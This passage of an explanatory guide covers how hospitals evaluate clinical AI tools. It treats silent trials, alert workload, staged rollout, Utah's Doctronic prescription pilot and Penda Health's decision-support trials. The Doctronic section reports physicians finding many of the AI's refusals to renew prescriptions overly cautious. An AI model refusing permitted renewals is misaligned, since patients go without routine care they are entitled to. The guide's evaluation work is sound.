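The main problem was the file format. The old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model on them, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

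The team had found this fix by experimenting on the trial's images, so it needed new ones to confirm it. It retrained the model on the old and new images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. Those rates imply that only about 73 of the roughly 365 kidneys the tool flagged needed surgery, so it still raised many false alarms.

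Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postcode. They report sensitivity above 90% in every group they could test and conclude that this supports the tool's safety. The groups were too small to support that conclusion. For example, the 100% sensitivity for girls is based on six obstructed kidneys, and the true figure could be as low as about 61%. They also report specificity above 50% in all groups, although their table shows 48% for swelling on the left.

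The definition of a correct answer also had a weakness. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon and the family.

The team also used the silent period to prepare for live use. New users could get a prediction in under a minute. Of 44 patients and families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported using AI in their care. Others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor or felt they didn't know enough about it, so the team knew what it would have to explain.

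### Can the ward cope with 114 alerts a week?

A silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would receive. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a week and 2% of them have the condition. The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

- Of the 20 patients with the condition, it flags 16 and misses four.
- Of the 980 without it, it flags 10%, or 98.
- That makes 114 alerts, of which 16 are right (14%).

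The share of alerts that are right is called the positive predictive value. It is low here because only 1 in 50 patients has the condition. If 10% of patients had the condition, the same tool would raise 170 alerts and 80 of them (47%) would be right. A vendor's figure from a specialist hospital may therefore be far too high for a general one.

To judge whether staff can bear the load, clinicians first agree what someone would have to do after each alert. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to examine the patient and check the chart, 114 alerts take 28.5 hours a week. The silent trial's data also let the team see what would happen at other thresholds:

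| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a week | Right | Missed cases | Nurse hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 80% | 214 | 18 (8%) | 2 | 54 |
| Planned | 80% | 90% | 114 | 16 (14%) | 4 | 28.5 |
| Higher | 60% | 97% | 41 | 12 (29%) | 8 | 10 |

The weekly total can hide a bad shift. If half the 114 alerts come from the emergency department between 4 p.m. and midnight, that is about eight an evening, or two hours of one nurse's time. On the busiest evening there might be 15, which would take nearly four hours. The team can show the nurse in charge the times of that evening's alerts and the staff rota, and ask who would have answered the alerts and what work they would have interrupted.

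Clinicians should also ask how many of the correct alerts would have given them new information. If staff had already started treating ten of the 16 patients, the hospital would spend 28.5 hours to find six patients sooner, or nearly five hours per patient. That could be worthwhile for sepsis, which can kill within hours, but probably not for a condition that staff would pick up safely the next morning.

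If the workload is too heavy, the hospital can raise the alert threshold, but the tool will then miss more patients. The hospital could also have a nurse spend two minutes on each chart and examine only the patients who look worrying. If 40 of the 114 patients looked worrying, the work would fall to about 14 hours, but the team would have to check that the nurse wasn't ruling out patients who were ill.

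The same software can produce very different numbers of alerts at different hospitals. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. At that sensitivity, the published rates imply alerts for about 190 of every 1,000 patients at Michigan and about 50 at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. The numbers differed this much even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients.

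These calculations count one alert per patient, but the sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or mute 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total substantially but didn't make the alerts more accurate.

Muting can also hide useful alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the same model at another health system, without local tuning, and its AUROC fell to 0.53 with muting. The researchers think that early false alarms silenced later, more useful alerts for the same patients. A team that plans to mute alerts should first apply the muting rule to its silent trial data and count the cases it would miss.

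### How hospitals have run silent trials

Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues looked for every silent trial of medical AI published from 2015 to 2025. Their review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Nature Health* in February 2026. They identified 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria. Campanella and colleagues note that the 75 came from 16 countries. The researchers who ran the trials used so many different names, descriptions and reasons for them that the results were hard to compare.

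Nearly all the papers reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer reported that anyone had checked the tool's outputs against patients' actual conditions at the site where it was running, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. A team can calculate an AUROC without a clinician reviewing a single patient, for example by taking the right answers from billing codes. If the codes omit patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, the tool's correct identification of those patients will be counted as an error.

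Human factors also received relatively little attention, including how people would interact with the tool and whether anyone had consulted staff and patients. Researchers can't observe staff using the outputs during a silent trial, but they can still involve staff, as the SickKids team did.

The review may also make silent trials look more successful than they are, because hospitals have little reason to publish a trial of a tool they then dropped. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review who formerly worked at SickKids, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" in the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI*.

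McCradden leads that project, whose name stands for Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials. There were no international guidelines for silent trials when the review came out, and the project aims to write them, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Its members prefer the term "translational trial", partly because "silent" sounds secretive. They also want these trials to cover more than accuracy, including human factors, cybersecurity, law, cost and environmental effects.

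CANAIRI has finished a first round of surveys and interviews but has not yet issued final guidelines. Adelaide University's *Bridging Healthcare Gaps with AI* gives mid-2027 as the expected date, with drafts coming out in stages before then. The wide scope could be a problem for small hospitals, some of which may skip the trial if they have to assess environmental effects before running a tool in the background. The guidelines should therefore make clear which checks are essential.

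Kwong and colleagues provide a short list of questions about changes in the data, differences between patient groups, fit with clinical work, and the views of staff and patients. A hospital could use that list now, and also have a clinician check the answers treated as correct and count the alerts.

### Seeing a danger and withholding it

Suppose the tool flags a woman for sepsis at 2 a.m., while the night staff think she has a minor infection. A doctor on the evaluation team can see the alert, but the night staff can't.

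The argument for saying nothing is that nobody yet knows whether the alerts are any good. In the example above, 86% of them are wrong, and passing them all on would mean using an untested tool, which could lead to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics. The woman is also getting the same care she would have had without the trial.

That argument no longer holds once the doctor opens the patient's chart and sees that her blood pressure is collapsing. The doctor now has a clinical finding as well as an alert, and the trial is no excuse for ignoring it. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020) discuss a related case in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, which is researchers' duty to monitor and intervene when software analyses large amounts of data about people's mental health. Hospital patients at least have staff nearby who may notice the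 danger without an alert.

There are no agreed guidelines on when to tell the treating team about a finding, so the hospital has to write its own rule before the trial begins. A reasonable rule is to contact the team whenever a clinician has checked the record or image and believes that the patient faces serious harm the team may not know about. An alert from the tool wouldn't be enough on its own. The rule should name the person to phone, including at night.

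The team could avoid the dilemma by opening the results only after patients have gone home. This is defensible for a sepsis score of unknown accuracy, because the alternative is a second clinical team working around the clock. The team still has a duty to act on what the reviewers find. If an image reader marks a lung tumour that the radiologist missed, telling the patient three weeks later could still save her life. Three weeks is far too late for a collapsed lung, so a team testing an image reader for emergencies has a stronger reason to check the flagged images the same day.

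When someone tells the treating clinicians what the tool found, the evaluation team keeps the tool's original output in the results and records that the patient's care changed. If this happens three times in the first two weeks, the hospital has found a problem with its ordinary care and should fix it whether or not it buys the tool.

Ethics committees often allow low-risk research without individual consent. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* gives the example of a Canadian trial that compared two temperatures of dialysis fluid in 15,413 patients. A silent trial changes treatment less than that trial did, so the case for a waiver is stronger. The hospital still has to protect the data, particularly if it shares them with the vendor.

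Even when a silent trial doesn't need patients' consent, the hospital should tell them about it. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that patients should at least be told when their data are used in an AI trial that may affect clinical decisions. A silent trial isn't supposed to affect those decisions, but it can if someone shows the tool's output to the treating clinicians, so the hospital should put up a notice explaining the trial and that possibility. For an ambient scribe, a notice isn't enough. The tool has to record the consultation, so the doctor should ask the patient first.

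### What hidden outputs can't show

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to a tool, because they don't see its output. The silent test of Emory's fluid tool showed whether it put patients in the right group. When the tool later went live in a randomised trial, it raised 1,378 alerts, and clinicians cancelled or dismissed 26.3% of them.

In the sepsis example, the tool correctly flags 16 patients a week. If nurses dismissed 26% of alerts at random, about 12 of those patients would get a prompt examination. After a month in which 86% of alerts were false, they might ignore most alerts, and perhaps only four of the 16 would get one. The silent trial's sensitivity would be 80% in both cases.

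Staff may also follow wrong advice, so the team measures this tendency, called automation bias, in simulation. Which outputs the tool displays can change the mistakes clinicians make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians in which withholding the AI's wrong predictions, along with some right ones, reduced the harm from automation bias but increased missed diagnoses.

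For the same reason, a silent trial can't show that patients will benefit. *AI as an intervention* (2025) treats silent trials as a way to choose and check a model before the more expensive trials that measure patients' outcomes. A good silent result justifies switching the tool on for a few beds, but not across the whole hospital. This limited rollout should have named staff to answer the alerts and rules for when to stop, as *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) proposes for a tool that predicts kidney injury.

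## Introducing the tool into live care

In a staged introduction, the hospital switches the tool on for a few users, reviews everything it produces, and gives it to more people only if the results meet conditions written in advance. This is the first stage at which staff act on the outputs, so the tool's errors can now harm patients. The team can also find out whether busy clinicians catch them.

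### Stages and stopping rules

Suppose the trust in the allergy example introduces its ambient scribe in three stages.

| Stage | Users | What the team reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (four weeks) | Five doctors in one clinic | All 400 or so notes, by the next working day |
| 2 (eight weeks) | 30 doctors in three clinics | Each new user's first 20 notes, then a random 10% |
| 3 | Everyone | A smaller regular sample |

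In stage 1, reviewers check the scribe's draft and the doctor's signed note against the recording to find out how often the scribe is wrong and how many of its errors the doctors missed. Reviewing 400 notes at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, so the trust can't do this for many users at once.

The trust also writes down its stopping rules:

- Stop using the scribe everywhere if one of its errors contributes to serious harm.
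- Pause if a signed note contains an error that could cause severe harm or death.
- Pause if 10 or more of the first 100 drafts contain an error that could cause at least moderate harm.

The team can calculate in advance how often each rule is likely to take effect. In output review, 5% of notes had an error that could cause at least moderate harm. If that is still the true rate, the chance of finding 10 or more such notes in 100 drafts is only 3%. The chance is about 94% if the true rate is 15%, but only about 55% if it is 10%, so the team would often miss a doubling of the error rate. Checking more often catches more problems but also causes more false alarms. If the team applied the rule to five separate batches of 100, a scribe with a 5% error rate would have a 13% chance of at least one unnecessary pause.

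The rule about signed notes is much more likely to cause a pause. Output review found potentially severe or fatal errors in about 0.4% of notes, so about two of the 400 drafts would contain one. If doctors miss 40% of these errors, as they did with missing allergies in simulation, there is about an even chance that at least one will reach a signed note during stage 1. The trust should therefore plan for this pause and decide beforehand what would justify restarting.

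Somebody on every shift needs the authority to switch the scribe off without calling a meeting. Doctors must still be able to write notes without it, and the team has to correct any bad notes already in patients' records. Before restarting the scribe, the team should find the cause of the problem and test the fix on the cases that led to the pause.

### What DECIDE-AI asks early studies to report

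DECIDE-AI, published in May 2022, is a reporting guideline for small, early studies of AI decision support in live care. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that apply to most medical research. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reprints the full checklist.

Under its safety guidance, researchers should explain how they defined and looked for significant errors and malfunctions. They should list the errors and state how often each occurred, its apparent cause, whether anyone could correct it and how it might have affected care. They should also report any risks or harm to patients, including indirect harm.

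On human factors, it recommends reporting who the users were, how the researchers trained them, how often they used the tool, and whether they used it as intended. Researchers should also report how easy the tool was to use, how users' performance changed with practice, and when and why users rejected its advice. If the software changed during the study, researchers should report when it changed and what difference the change made.

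Published studies have left out most of this. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, and found that on average they reported 30.3% of the AI-specific items and 84.7% of the general ones. None explained how it identified errors or dealt with risks to patients, and none evaluated usability.

That result is partly unfair to the studies. Many came out before the guideline, and the reviewers counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if its patients had given informed consent. Some of the 19 may therefore have tested only how well software classified eye scans, with no users to report on.

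Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, used stricter criteria, including only studies that had used a tool in real care and compared an outcome other than its accuracy with a control group. The six studies that qualified reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items, and none reported whether the AI had made errors or malfunctioned. At least three of these studies also predate the guideline, but the researchers should have reported errors even without it.

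A hospital can use the DECIDE-AI checklist for its own stage 1 report. The checklist covers only what to report, so the hospital still has to decide how many errors it will accept.

### Physician review before autonomy in Utah

In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state has waived some of its rules for the pilot, which covers about 190 drugs. The system can't start new treatments, change existing ones or prescribe controlled substances.

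Utah's Doctronic pilot has three phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In phase one, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after it goes to the pharmacy. In phase three, physicians check only a random sample. In all three phases, the system must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician.

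Accounts differ on when the system can move to the next phase. Healthesystems reports that phase one covers the first 250 patients and that physicians will then review every decision for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) puts the first threshold at 250 renewals in each category of medicine, followed by checks on 10% of later cases.

The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. Even if physicians found no harmful renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year. At that rate, 240 out of 20,000 patients would have harmful renewals.

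Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

| AI's decision | Requests | What the physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first physician agreed with 655 and wanted more information on 65 |
| Don't renew | 280 | Physicians agreed with 193 and found 87 overly cautious |

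The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed the ones the first had questioned, and at least one of the two thought the decision was appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The 97% figure is too high because the second physician saw only the questioned cases, so 91% is a better guide. Even that may be too high, since the physicians worked for Doctronic and may have been inclined to accept the AI's recommendations. The state has started an independent review.

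Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the physicians' reviews under the old settings will provide little evidence about the additional renewals. The company should restart the count of reviews for those cases.

Physicians could judge only the information the AI had gathered, which may be incomplete. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the pharmacy records the system relies on lack the blood results and hospital letters found in a full medical record, so they may not show that a doctor has recently stopped a drug. The office still recommended encouraging, rather than requiring, patients to share their full records, because many ordinary renewals also happen without them. It acknowledged that the missing information matters most in long-term conditions, the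 kind the pilot treats.

The memorandum also shows why expert review should continue during a staged launch. State reviewers had removed some risky drugs before launch, and the list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine blood tests. Four months into the pilot, after public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug with serious risks, and requiring blood tests for three drugs that prevent clots and one diuretic.

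Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The state refused because physicians were still checking every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for phase one, but it doesn't justify moving to phase two. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote to the board that the system had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but gave no figure for this.

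About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October, the state's programme included pilots by three other companies, and two large health systems had signed on.

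### The Penda quality-improvement study

Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, replaced its original LLM tool with one that checks the clinician's notes in the background. A green light means no concerns and a yellow one offers advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the introduction of an AI decision support tool at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic and ran it silently for the other half to see what alerts they would have received. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the results add up to 39,579.

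Penda used the first month as an induction period, training staff, watching them work and adjusting the alerts. The tool had worked well in testing but slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so its advice often arrived too late. A trial with five clinicians might not have revealed this fault, so a hospital should check again that outputs arrive on time whenever it adds users.

At first, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as those who couldn't see them. Penda then coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

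To measure errors, 108 physicians reviewed notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. After the induction month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

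These are relative reductions. The paper also reports that one diagnostic error was avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14, so readers can work out the approximate error rates.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | 35% | 29% | 5.5 points |
| Visits with a treatment error | 57% | 49% | 7.2 points |

The physicians still found a treatment error in nearly half the visits with the tool. But they often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them reviewed about a quarter of the visits, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. Random disagreement would probably make a real difference between the groups look smaller, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

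A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about 20% longer than their colleagues'. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore have been better documentation. Patients' own reports didn't settle the question. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't answer.

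OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model runs the tool, paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI and most of the others for Penda. Random assignment and blinded review make the findings more credible than an ordinary company report, but they needed independent confirmation.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the group with the tool and five in the group without it. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to warn about a problem, such as a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

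Each group also had one death. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool, running hidden from clinicians, had raised several red alerts. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after it had recommended giving oxygen. This happened early in the induction period, when red alerts weren't reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians before confirming that they could see the tool's most urgent warnings. A hospital should confirm this before starting stage 1.

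### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later, larger and more independent test of the new tool. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

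The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians separately reviewed each possible failure. Neither the assistants nor these two physicians knew which group a patient was in. A third physician decided if the two couldn't agree.

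| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment, the odds ratio for failure with the tool was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this corresponds to roughly 23% fewer failures. The interval includes 1, the value for no difference, so the trial didn't show that the tool reduced failures.

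The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, which favours the group without the tool. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

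An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Clinic A treats sicker patients than Clinic B and has more clinicians with the tool.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic but worse overall, because most of those treated with it are at the clinic where more patients do badly with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjustment in effect compares patients within the same clinic, and it also keeps a single clinician with many patients from having too much influence.

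The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is less certain than it looks. There were only 196 treatment failures, and the paper's main tables don't break them down by clinic, so readers can't check how much each clinic contributed to the reversal. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these aren't 14 independent confirmations.

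News reports need to give both figures. NPR reported a "23% decrease" that wasn't statistically significant, without mentioning that treatment failures were slightly more common with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw percentages, which make the tool look slightly harmful.

A hospital that assigns a tool to some of its clinicians can reduce the problem by randomising clinicians separately within each ward or clinic. Penda did this in the earlier study, but the patients still weren't evenly spread, because some clinicians see far more patients than others. So before it sees the results, the hospital should plan to adjust for ward or clinic.

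### Judging adverse events

An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient during a trial, whatever the cause. In adjudication, clinicians decide whether the tool was responsible. In the Kenyan trial, a study physician reviewed each suspected event with the lead researcher, and an independent panel of six family physicians made the final decision. The researchers reported every serious event to a separate safety board within 48 hours. The board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

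The panel judged that the tool caused none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths). Such judgements are difficult because the panel has to guess what the clinician would have done without the tool. False reassurance from a green light is especially hard to detect because it will look like an ordinary missed diagnosis in the record.

Comparing the two groups avoids this guesswork. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds of these events by more than two thirds or nearly doubled them.

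A hospital introducing a tool can adapt this procedure. Without seeing the tool's output, two clinicians first decide whether the patient came to harm and whether better care would have prevented it. They then look at the output and record whether the tool gave bad advice, missed the problem, or gave good advice that the clinician ignored.

### The review of 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed the tool's advice in 1,000 cases with a red alert.

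| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The advice was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

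At most 195 of these 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who followed the advice fully, so most must have come from clinicians who did not. Since 92% of the advice was safe or mostly safe, clinicians probably ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. In the earlier review of Penda's original tool, however, more than half of the harmful advice reached the final record. As in simulation, a hospital needs to count both kinds of mistake.

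Even a small share of unsafe advice can affect many visits. By the end of the quality-improvement study, 35% of visits with the tool began with a red alert. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate 140,000 would have red alerts. If 4.2% of those included unsafe or inappropriate advice, that would be about 5,900 visits. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool displayed a green light when something was wrong.

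### Did the trial show that the tool was safe?

The researchers conclude in the abstract that LLM assistance "was safe", but they warn in the discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and that similar results in the two groups don't prove equal safety. The warning is right, and the abstract should have included it.

The panel attributed no serious events to the tool among 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per 10,000. At that rate, the tool would seriously harm about 256 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no such event. These figures hold only if the panel recognised every harm the tool caused and all harm appeared within 14 days. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment straight away, for whom a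 mistake could have been most dangerous.

The trial found no sign of common harm but couldn't rule out rare harm. Its estimates ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so the tool is unlikely to have made ordinary care much worse.

The results apply to the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A newer model may well give better advice, but it could also respond more slowly or raise alerts more often. Penda can easily replace the model without rebuilding the rest of the tool, but it should start with a few users because nobody has tested the new model with the tool in live care.

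### Designs for a hospital that can't run a large trial

Most hospitals can't enrol 10,000 patients, but they can choose how to introduce the tool so that they learn something from it.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Everyone starts on the same day, and the hospital compares results from before and after | Anything else that changed may explain the difference |
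| Staggered | Wards start one after another, in random order | The analysis is complicated, and staff may copy ideas from wards that have already started |
| Randomised | Chance decides which clinicians or wards get the tool | Some staff have to work without it throughout, and small trials give vague answers |

Before-and-after studies are the easiest to run but also the easiest to misread. Gupta and colleagues include one from an intensive care unit in Taiwan that tested a tool for deciding when patients could come off a ventilator. After the tool was introduced, hospital stays were 3.9 days shorter, but time on the ventilator fell by only about 0.7 days, a difference that could have been due to chance. The data came from 2019 to 2023, so changes during the COVID-19 pandemic may explain at least part of the reduction in hospital stays.

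A staggered introduction helps separate a tool's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a hospital introduces its sepsis score on six wards, two at a time. On the first two wards, the share of sepsis patients who get antibiotics within an hour rises from 60% to 70%. Over the same period, it rises from 60% to 66% on the four wards still waiting. A before-and-after study of the first two wards would show a 10-point gain, but the waiting wards suggest that only about four of those points are due to the tool. The order has to be random because otherwise the keenest wards would go first, and they might have improved without the tool.

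The outcome matters as much as the design. For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of patients needed in each is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates the hospital expects without and with the tool. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise in prompt antibiotics from 60% to 70% takes 353 patients per group. At 20 sepsis patients a week, the hospital would need about eight months. Detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000 per group, or nearly 12 years. Both numbers would be higher if the hospital randomised wards or clinicians instead of individual patients.

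How quickly patients get antibiotics is worth measuring, but faster treatment doesn't prove that patients benefit. In the Kenyan trial, the panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool, but the trial couldn't show that the tool reduced treatment failures. A single hospital should therefore use large trials for evidence about deaths, and its own rollout to find out whether staff respond well to the tool and whether its errors reach patients.

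For most hospitals, a staggered introduction is the best choice. It fits the rollout they already planned, every ward eventually gets the tool, and the stopping rules can apply at each step. If a hospital has enough licences for only half its doctors, it can choose them by lottery and so run a small randomised trial at almost no extra cost. Hospitals should also check who actually has access, because a settings error in the Kenyan trial gave the tool to some clinicians who were meant to work without it.

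## Monitoring the tool after rollout

After rollout, the vendor may update the tool, the hospital may buy a new scanner, or doctors may stop reading the output closely. A clinical team can detect many of these changes without technical access, but it has to keep checking for as long as the hospital uses the tool.

### What to track

The most useful check is a monthly random audit. Reviewers score, say, 100 of the month's notes on the same sheet they used in output review. For an ambient scribe, they compare the recording with both the draft and the signed note, because the tool and the doctors' checking can get worse independently. Suppose 8% of drafts contain an error that could affect care, and doctors usually correct half of them, which leaves errors in 4% of signed notes. If the doctors stop reading the drafts, the rate in signed notes rises to 8%, even though the scribe is no worse.

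Other warning signs come from information the hospital already has or can easily collect.

| What to track | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, with reasons | A short list of reasons in the software | Fewer overrides may mean better advice or less checking |
| Later diagnoses that contradict the tool | Pathology results, later scans, discharge letters | If an alert leads to early treatment, the illness may never develop, and the alert will look false |
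| Complaints | Complaints office, patients who read their notes online | Patients can't complain about an alert they never knew about |
| Results by patient group | The audit, split by age, sex or language | Small groups give very uncertain rates |
| Software versions | Vendor notices and a dated log | Vendors may not announce small changes |

Clinicians' reasons for overriding the tool are more useful than the total number of overrides. If most clinicians who dismiss a sepsis alert choose "already treating", the alert comes too late. If most choose "wrong data", the technical staff should check the data feed. The team also has to review the advice clinicians accepted. If overrides fall from 12% to 6% of recommendations, but the audit shows that 10% of recommendations are still wrong, clinicians are accepting at least four wrong recommendations in every 100.

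An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one group of patients. If 10% of patients speak English as a second language and the error rate in their notes rises from 4% to 12%, the overall rate rises only to 4.8%. A monthly sample of 100 notes would include only about ten from these patients, so the team should take a separate sample of perhaps 60 of their notes every three months.

Participants at a workshop described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* agreed that several minor updates can together change a tool's risks, even if none matters alone. When a hospital reruns its saved test cases on a new version, it should therefore compare the results with those from both the previous version and the version it originally approved.

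### Trigger tools

A trigger tool is a list of clues that a patient may have been harmed. For example, an order for naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, may mean that the patient was given too much morphine. When a trigger is found, a clinician reads the record to find out what happened. In the best-known version, the Global Trigger Tool from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the US, reviewers look for triggers in a random sample of records. A hospital with electronic records can search all of them.

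To adapt the method to AI, the team pairs a clinical event with what the tool did, or failed to do, shortly before.

| Tool | Possible trigger |
|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | A patient needs treatment for an allergic reaction within a week of a consultation the scribe recorded |
| Chest X-ray reader | A CT scan shows a collapsed lung within three days of an X-ray the tool didn't flag |
| Sepsis score | A patient with sepsis moves to intensive care without an alert in the previous 12 hours |
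| LLM that advises on urgency | A patient goes to the emergency department within three days of being told to wait |

Trigger searches can find severe errors much faster than a random audit. In the output review, about 0.4% of notes contained an error that could cause severe harm or death, so reviewers would have to read about 250 notes to find one, which takes 42 hours at ten minutes per note. If a trigger search produces 40 records a month and the scribe contributed to the problem in four of them, reviewers working at the same pace find four dangerous errors in seven hours.

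The search can't replace the audit, because nobody knows how many errors it misses. It won't find a patient who went to another hospital after an allergic reaction, or an error that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

### Reading the audit with a control chart

The audit result will vary from month to month by chance. A control chart plots each month's rate against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. For a usual error rate *p* and a sample of *n* notes, the upper limit is

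*p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 notes, of which 4% are usually faulty, the limit is about 9.9%, so the team investigates if it finds 10 or more faulty notes. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, the team will still find that many by chance about once every 12 years.

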